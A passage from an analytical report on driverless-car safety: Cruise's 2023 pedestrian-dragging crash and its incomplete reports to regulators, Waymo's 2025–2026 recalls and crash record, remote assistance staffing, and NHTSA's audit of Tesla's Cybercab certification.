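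By 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planner checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they would hit each other, so it was not set up to slow down for a woman stranded in the next lane with a car coming at her. Koopman points out that she might also have seen the Nissan and run back into the Cruise car's lane. Slowing down would therefore have made sense even if nobody could foresee where the Nissan would throw her.

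### Could it have stopped?

Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the car could have avoided her if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so only an instant response would have been enough. The software took another half a second to respond, and the car slowed by only half a mile an hour before it hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", but nearly all of the slowing came after contact.

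The software could have reacted sooner, because the Nissan hit her in full view of the car's cameras about two seconds before she landed. The recorded speeds imply that, when the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it later hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. Exponent still concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, unless the software would have needed more than two seconds to respond or would have braked only gently.

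Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Exponent estimated that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed just over a second to stop. They would have had 2.9 seconds, so most drivers would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. By that standard, a collision that a human couldn't have avoided may still be a failure for the car.

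### How the software lost her

The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and then its roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, Cruise's software was labelling and tracking her only intermittently, perhaps because a person tumbling over a car looks little like one who is walking. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

The car braked because its sensors detected something in the road ahead, and the software treated an unidentified object as a possible person. This was a sensible precaution, and much safer than Uber's assumption that unknown objects would stay still. But the software did not connect the object with the pedestrian it had been tracking seconds earlier.

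When the car hit her, its collision detection system registered the contact and used the tracked object's position just before the impact to work out which part of the car had hit her. The car's own body hid most of her from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software had no consistent track of her, and the position it used put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it recorded a side impact.

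Exponent says the missing label did not affect what the car did next, because after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person. The problem was that the software had the woman's position wrong, so better classification alone would not have fixed it. The software also needed to keep track of where she was when its sensors could no longer detect most of her.

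### Pulling over with a person underneath

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would make an emergency stop and stay there. If the software classified the collision as a less serious side impact, the car would move to the outermost lane and stop out of the way of traffic.

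The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane to its right. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if either the map or the impact location had been correct.

Instead, the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona to intervene. They connected within about five seconds of the collision, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes of a later interview, one operator said you could "see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this with the operator.

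The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software still had no record of a person underneath, but it registered the wheel's movement as a fault that limited the car's ability to drive, and stopped the car. If it had not registered a fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while it looked for somewhere to pull over.

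Cruise designed the pull-over as a way to reach a "minimal risk condition". The name is misleading because, as Koopman notes, such a stop need not be the car's least dangerous option. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape with another car, and San Francisco had complained for months about driverless cars blocking its streets. After contact with something that might be a person, however, the safer default is to stay still until a human has checked. An unnecessary stop holds up traffic until someone moves the car, which is much less serious than the risk of driving off and killing someone who survived the first impact.

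### What an attentive driver would have known

A driver who had watched the woman cross would have seen the Nissan hit her and throw her into the road ahead, then felt their own car hit something and run over it. If they could no longer see her in front of the car or beside it, the obvious conclusion would have been that she was underneath.

The car had collected much of the same evidence. A camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, and the collision detection system registered the second impact. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel ran over her. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of the left-hand camera until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software had no way to combine these signs to infer that a person was still there when the sensors could not see her properly.

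Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Not all drivers stop, and the person in the Nissan fled. A trained safety driver in the Cruise car probably could not have prevented the collision, but might well have braked before the car finished pulling forward, since it took seven seconds to do so and stop again.

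### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's staff worked out what had happened within hours. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in a post that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath, and by 6 a.m. managers were discussing it in a meeting of more than 100 people.

Until then, Cruise had been trying to correct news reports that blamed its car and did not mention the Nissan. Its objection to those reports was fair, but when senior managers learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian, they decided not to change the company's public statement. Well into the afternoon, Cruise was still telling journalists that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" and showing them a video that left out the dragging.

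With officials, Cruise's plan was to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel describes how this worked out:

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | What Cruise provided later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | The video cut out, and staff did not mention the dragging | The full video that afternoon; a written account on 3 November |
| DMV | The two sides disagree about what the video showed; staff did not mention the dragging | The full video on 13 October |
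| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | The full video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video played properly, and staff answered questions about the dragging | Not needed |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's staff had described the car's movement in their notes as the "Biggest issue candidly". NHTSA requires written reports that cover what happens after a crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first report. In its second, a week later, it said there were no updates. A paralegal had filed that report without a lawyer's review, although much of the company knew by then what had happened. Cruise disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward only in its third report, after General Motors, its majority owner, pressed for it.

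The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended said they had played the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but that a bad internet connection may have kept the DMV from seeing the end.

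Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise would have had little reason to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the video to NHTSA and discussing the dragging with the city. But there was evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed it. The finding deserves some caution because the lawyers were working for Cruise and General Motors, and they interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Cruise's staff could have avoided the dispute by telling each agency that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

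### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said it did so because the car's behaviour showed that the fleet might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and because Cruise had made the danger harder for it to judge by leaving out the dragging. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city.

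In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It updated the collision detection system and said that a car with the new version would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall addressed the most harmful error, but not the software's failure to anticipate danger in the next lane or its slow response when the woman landed in front of the car.

The day after the crash, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had reportedly called it an extremely rare event and decided with a colleague not to ground the fleet. Cruise's own analysis later estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year, which can be too many even though any one car would very rarely have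 one.

NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians before a collision. It had two crash reports from the company and had found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### The reports about children

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported that, according to internal Cruise documents, the company's cars might not take extra care around children, and Cruise had too little data on situations such as a child suddenly breaking away from an adult. After running simulations, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child in such a case.

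Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that its cars had never hit one on the road. The reply is consistent with the documents, because a fleet could easily drive a few million miles without meeting a child in one of these situations. The documents suggest that Cruise knew of a gap in its evidence while it was running cars with nobody inside to take over. They don't show that its cars were more likely than human drivers to hit children.

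### Penalties and closure

Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise faced a fine of up to $1.5 million in the CPUC's case and offered $75,000 to settle it, Fortune (2024) reported. The commission approved a $112,500 settlement in June 2024.

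The federal penalties were larger. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier.

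These sums were tiny for Cruise, which its parent, General Motors, had forecast could bring in $50 billion of revenue by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Losing its permits and regulators' trust did far more damage. Cruise resumed some testing with safety drivers in 2024, but in December General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance for privately owned cars.

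## Waymo's school bus and road closure failures, 2025 and 2026

After General Motors gave up on Cruise, Waymo was by far the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. By November 2026 it was running driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo told CBS News that it was giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets alone (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

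In the twelve months to that November, Waymo filed these five recalls over the way its cars drove:

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop arm out | New software, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
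| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | New software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; software unfinished |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | New software, finished in November 2026 |

A recall is a formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect. Waymo owns all these cars and updates their software remotely, so the cars can usually keep driving while it fixes the defect.

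### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers have to stop and wait until the bus has finished. On an undivided road in Texas, this includes drivers coming the other way.

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, Michigan Public (2025) reported. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening report, quoted by School Transportation News, describes a car with nobody in the driver's seat passing close to children getting off the bus, then driving along the bus's other side past the stop arm. The agency had a report of only one incident, but it judged that there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

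The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars detected the school buses and slowed or stopped for them. But Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Sometimes the software classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritized clearing the way over staying still, and the car drove past the stop arm.

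The rule about priority vehicles had been in place earlier without causing this problem. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. In 2016, Google's Lexus had hit a bus because its software wrongly predicted that the bus would give way. In 2025 the cars seem to have made roughly the opposite mistake, treating a bus that was waiting for children as one that was trying to get past.

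The new predictions broke something that had worked, though they may well have been better on average. Waymo didn't say in its filing whether they were, but a developer would be unlikely to release them otherwise.

The first incident that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers noticed that such incidents were becoming more common and found the cause. Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. It linked 12 citations but no collisions to the fault.

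### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", in a letter quoted by Government Technology. It had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to, in an email published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin at those hours in January.

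At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was on the other side of the road, picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

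The November update was aimed at a different problem. In this case, the car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote agent, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why. The agent may have had a poor view, hurried, or found it hard to judge the lights on a video feed. Under Waymo's setup, one wrong answer from someone more than a thousand miles away was enough to send the car past the bus.

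The Waymo car was also the first vehicle to stop. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the car moved off and one behind it. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall. That rate is relevant to how dangerous the cars are compared with people, but it is a poor excuse for a company that can program all its cars to wait.

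On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had found in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", Reuters reported.

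Most of the violations came after the November update, but this may be partly because that period was longer and because schools checked their bus cameras more carefully once they knew about the problem. Still, if the violations more or less ended in March, as Waymo's reply suggests, most of them happened in about three and a half months that included the Christmas holidays. The software had been on the road for only about two months before the update. The update may have reduced the rate of violations, but it can't have come close to solving the problem that winter.

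The eight months without a citation are more encouraging and suggest that something Waymo did later worked better. But they include a summer holiday of more than two months, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records the car and the authorities act on the recording. The incident of 22 September 2025, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, did not lead to a citation.

### Through the gaps between cones

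Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The first problems described in the construction zone recall were six incidents in Phoenix the following April, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Cars drove past signs that closed a ramp and into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had ways to help its cars recognize closures better.

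On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone that month. Slade told CBS News that there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Police chased it before it left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. The car had no safety driver to brake, and the couple could only sit there.

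In its filing, Waymo gives two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing doesn't name those hazards, but a lorry braking suddenly ahead could be one. Suppose the lane to the right is empty and closed off by cones with gaps wide enough for a car. If the planner assigns a small penalty to crossing the cones and a large one to getting close to the lorry, it will rate the closed lane as the safest place to go, even though there may be workers further along it.

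Human drivers see a row of cones as a barrier. Software can detect each cone correctly and still treat the gaps between them as road, so better cone classification alone would not be enough. The software also has to recognize that the cones close the whole lane, and the planner has to give that closure more weight than most other factors.

Maps can help with closures that the authorities announce in advance. Waymo's remedy included changes to how it identifies planned construction and keeps its cars out. The new software was also meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might already be in one. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because the software can do it without first confirming that the car is in a construction zone.

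Waymo stopped all freeway rides in May, began installing the new software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

### California's freeway ban

The June remedy did not fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The California DMV said that on 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, Waymo made a change to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, another three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the filing, as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo said that none of these incidents caused a collision or an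 injury.

The DMV's other example happened on 6 November, when the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

Most drivers quickly understand that an officer weaving a patrol car slowly across a freeway wants everyone to stay behind it. Software could identify the patrol car and measure its speed and position precisely, yet still treat it as a slow vehicle to overtake. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the Waymo car had also failed to detect some of an officer's hand movements.

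On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, saying their repeated incursions into construction zones were "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

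Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on the software at the end of the month.

This response was more limited than the DMV's 2023 suspension of Cruise, which took all of that company's driverless cars off the state's roads. Waymo could keep driving on surface streets, where the DMV had not found the same danger. But the DMV acted only after the same type of failure had happened repeatedly. Because a software fault affects the whole fleet, several cars could make the same mistake at the same closure.

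### An officer out of sight

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives details from the filing. On 8 May an officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

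Waymo's software failed to retain an officer's order to stop, much as Cruise's software had lost track of the woman under its car in 2023. Such an order remains in force until the officer cancels it, even if a lorry is in the way. Waymo finished installing its fix on 6 November, six months after the collision.

### Floodwater, and a child in Santa Monica

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed the car, but didn't stop it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down was not enough, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

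Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This approach depends on predicting which roads will flood. In May, Waymo had to pause its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

The collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January is harder to classify as a failure. A Waymo car hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV across the street towards an elementary school. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the collision happened at drop-off time within two blocks of the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

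Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car reacted better than most people would have. But the approach speed is a fixed input to the model, and it matters more than almost anything else here.

A car that brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance loses a fixed amount of the *square* of its speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour uses up 17² − 6², or 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. With the same braking from the same place, a car approaching at just under 16 miles an hour would have stopped before it reached the child. This calculation is rough, and it is easy to pick a better speed afterwards. Still, a careful driver outside a school, with parked vehicles hiding the pavement, might well have chosen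 to go slower than 17. The software reacted quickly, but that does not settle whether it should have slowed down beforehand in case a child appeared.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo answers most criticism by saying that its cars crash much less than human drivers do. Potter reported that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Those are Waymo's own figures, but peer-reviewed work also supports this kind of claim.

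Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers driving with nobody at the wheel up to the end of January 2025. They took crash data from the reports companies must send to NHTSA and mileage from Waymo. Their human baseline used crash data for the same kinds of vehicle on the same kinds of road in the places where Waymo operated.

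Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers also divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions:

| Collisions between vehicles at junctions | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
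| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Even at the end of the first interval least favorable to Waymo, its cars had about an eighth as many of these injury crashes per mile as human drivers. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and this is far better evidence than anyone had for Google's test fleet.

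Waymo employees wrote the study, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check its count of Waymo crashes because NHTSA publishes the crash reports. The human baseline is harder to establish, partly because researchers have to adjust for unreported minor crashes. The baseline also includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic, but not for judging whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

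Koopman, who criticised Cruise's account of its 2023 crash, has argued that it is too early to say whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. This study covers too few miles to tell. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in its 56.7 million miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and even if it had stayed at 2 million a week, it would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026. The number of deaths should therefore soon help show whether its cars are safer, but those miles cover several versions of the software, including the one in use when its cars drove past school buses.

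For *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed the federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. It also reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The falling rate matters more if each Waymo trip replaces a trip by a human driver. If the cars instead add traffic, some of those accidents would not otherwise have happened.

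The study's crash record doesn't contradict the recalls, because most of the failures in them never became crashes. The 25 school bus violations in Austin and Atlanta add nothing to a crash rate, and neither do the 11 closed-lane incidents of that autumn. Children rarely step out in front of a moving car at a school bus, so a fleet could pass many buses before it hit anyone, and its crash record would look excellent until then. The study's data also end nine months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so the record is only weak support for letting its cars back on freeways, though it is a good reason to let them drive on city streets.

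### The staff who answer the cars' questions

Waymo's remote assistance agents advise the cars but do not drive them, and the company says the software can reject their suggestions. In Austin, however, the software accepted the agent's "No" and the car drove on.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any one time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. It had about 3,000 cars then, or about 43 for each agent. Nobody could watch 43 cars the way a safety driver watches one, and Waymo's agents instead wait until a car sends a request for help.

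It is much less clear how often the cars request help, but the number of agents limits it. If an average request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents working without a pause could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. The real number must be well below that, or cars would constantly be waiting in the road for an agent. This suggests that the cars do nearly all their driving without help, as Waymo claims.

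The arrangement works less well when many cars need help at the same moment. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. In the invented example of 30-second requests, if 700 cars asked at once, the last ones would wait four and a half minutes for an agent.

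Speed is the other difficulty, because delay becomes a serious problem at 70 miles an hour, as Hawkins told KJZZ. A car at that speed travels more than 150 metres in five seconds, which gives an agent little time to receive a question, look at the picture and reply. On a city street the car can usually stop and wait for an answer, as it did in Austin, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous.

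When a Waymo car asks a person for help, the request is more or less another form of some of the handovers that Google's test cars requested themselves. The important difference is that a Waymo car has to be safe while it waits for an answer.

Remote assistance can't replace the takeovers that test drivers started without an alert. A car that drives between two cones because the lane beyond looks clear won't request help, since it hasn't detected a problem. Waymo's June remedy allowed for more remote assistance once a car had entered a freeway construction zone. That may get the car out sooner, but the car must first recognise that it is in a construction zone, and by then it is already among the workers.

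Waymo is still testing on freeways outside its driverless service, with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel", a spokesperson told Kelety (2026) for *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. These specialists are safety drivers, who do the same job as Google's test drivers did in 2014.

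## Tesla's Cybercab and federal vehicle rules, 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, though nobody uses them during a ride. Tesla's two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

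California's permits govern who may run a driverless service, while the audit concerns the car itself, which must meet federal safety standards whether a person or a computer drives it. Most of those standards were written when all drivers were human.

### The maker certifies and the agency checks

The United States does not approve new cars before they go on sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and the agency checks afterwards. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a manufacturer may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading on an important point.

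Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, reported that regulators investigate only certifications they believe might violate federal rules. The Cybercab audit is therefore a sign that regulators have doubts, but not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong.

Self-certification works well when a standard requires a measurable result, such as a stopping distance, because NHTSA can test the car and catch a manufacturer that got it wrong. It works less well when the dispute is about whether a standard applies at all, because the manufacturer decides that for itself, and passengers may be riding in the car before NHTSA has reviewed the decision.

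The federal standards deal with equipment and crash protection. None of those in force in 2026 tests whether an automated driving system can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle or wait for a school bus, so Waymo's cars did not violate any of them by driving past school buses. The Cybercab drives with cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, and no federal standard addresses whether cameras are enough. NHTSA is working on separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic, according to EVwire.

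### Rules written for hands, feet and eyes

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath to 21 requests. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) lists six standards that it covers:

| Standard | Subject | Where it assumes a human driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | Controls and warning lights | Someone has to reach the controls and see the lights |
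| 102 | Gear display | Someone has to see which gear the car is in |
| 108 | Lights and turn signals | The signal cancels when the steering wheel turns back |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear-view camera | Someone looks at them |
| 126 | Stability control | A light warns the driver of a fault |
| 135 | Brakes | A foot control activates them |

For several of these, Tesla can argue that the Cybercab achieves the purpose by other means. Software can switch off a turn signal without a steering wheel, and it doesn't need a warning light. The brake standard is much harder to satisfy this way. It requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no foot control.

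NHTSA dealt with the same problem in February 2016, after Google asked how the standards would apply to its small prototypes, which had no steering wheel or pedals. The agency's chief counsel wrote to Chris Urmson that NHTSA would treat the self-driving system as the "driver", since nobody in the car could drive it. This made it possible to interpret rules about what the driver must be able to see or control, but Google would still have needed a way to prove that its software met them.

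The letter did not solve the brake problem. The brake standard requires a pedal without specifying who uses it, so Google would have needed an exemption or a change in the rule even if the software counted as the driver.

In its guide for emergency workers, Tesla says that some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing. NHTSA also asked Tesla whether it attached such controls to certify the car and then removed them. If so, the car might have met the standards when Tesla certified it, but federal law prohibits manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative.

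RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reported that the agency also asked whether passengers can move the car through its touchscreen. Emergency workers can do so after showing identification to a camera on the side of the car. Letting people move the car this way could weaken an argument that the standards don't apply because only software ever drives it.

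### Tesla's position

Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already complies with every applicable standard and needs no exemption. NHTSA asked Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable to a car without a driver, and Lambert expects the company's defence to rest mainly on the argument that some don't apply.

Tesla has a reasonable safety argument for omitting the brake pedal. A pedal would prevent few crashes in a car that no passenger is meant to drive, and a passenger who pressed it by accident on a fast road could cause one. NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive.

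The proposal is less helpful to Tesla's legal case, because NHTSA would have little need to remove the pedal requirement if it already didn't apply to such cars. This is not conclusive, since an agency may rewrite a rule just to make it clearer. But when NHTSA announced the audit, it stated that "existing standards remain in force" until the changes are complete. In 2022, when it adapted its crash protection rules to cars without manual controls, it also wrote that further changes would "likely be necessary" before a company could sell, without an exemption, a car operated solely by software.

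Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that either Tesla's reading of the rules will hold up or the federal government will change them before the disagreement matters. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors that the company had discussed the car openly with NHTSA for years and saw the agency as a partner. But a new rule would not make an earlier certificate true. If NHTSA decided that the first Cybercabs did not comply, Tesla could not fix the problem by sending the cars new software, as Waymo did with its recalled cars.

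### After the deadline

NHTSA wanted Tesla's answers by 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and the agency gave it until 30 October. If a company does not answer fully, it can be fined as much as $27,874 for each day of delay, with a cap of roughly $139 million on any one set of connected violations, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. At that daily rate, a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, so the fines alone would put little pressure on a company of Tesla's size unless NHTSA counted many violations at once.

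Tesla met the deadline, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version of its response was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." The only substantial public document is the 30-page guide for emergency workers, which does not explain how Tesla certified the brakes or the missing mirrors.

NHTSA can read the full answers. Its chief counsel decides whether they stay confidential and could require Tesla to release a public version, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since test results may help a competitor build a similar car. It is harder to see why Tesla's reading of a published federal rule should be a trade secret. Passengers and anyone else who wants to build a car without pedals would benefit from knowing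 it.

NHTSA has not announced a finding that the Cybercab fails any standard, and Tesla has kept expanding. The company opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas on 19 November. It has also invited selected customers to buy one for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription, with deliveries planned for December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Private sales make the outcome of the audit more important. Tesla can call its own taxis back to a depot in an evening, but a private owner whose car turned out not to comply could be left with one that cannot be driven manually.

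### The first crashes

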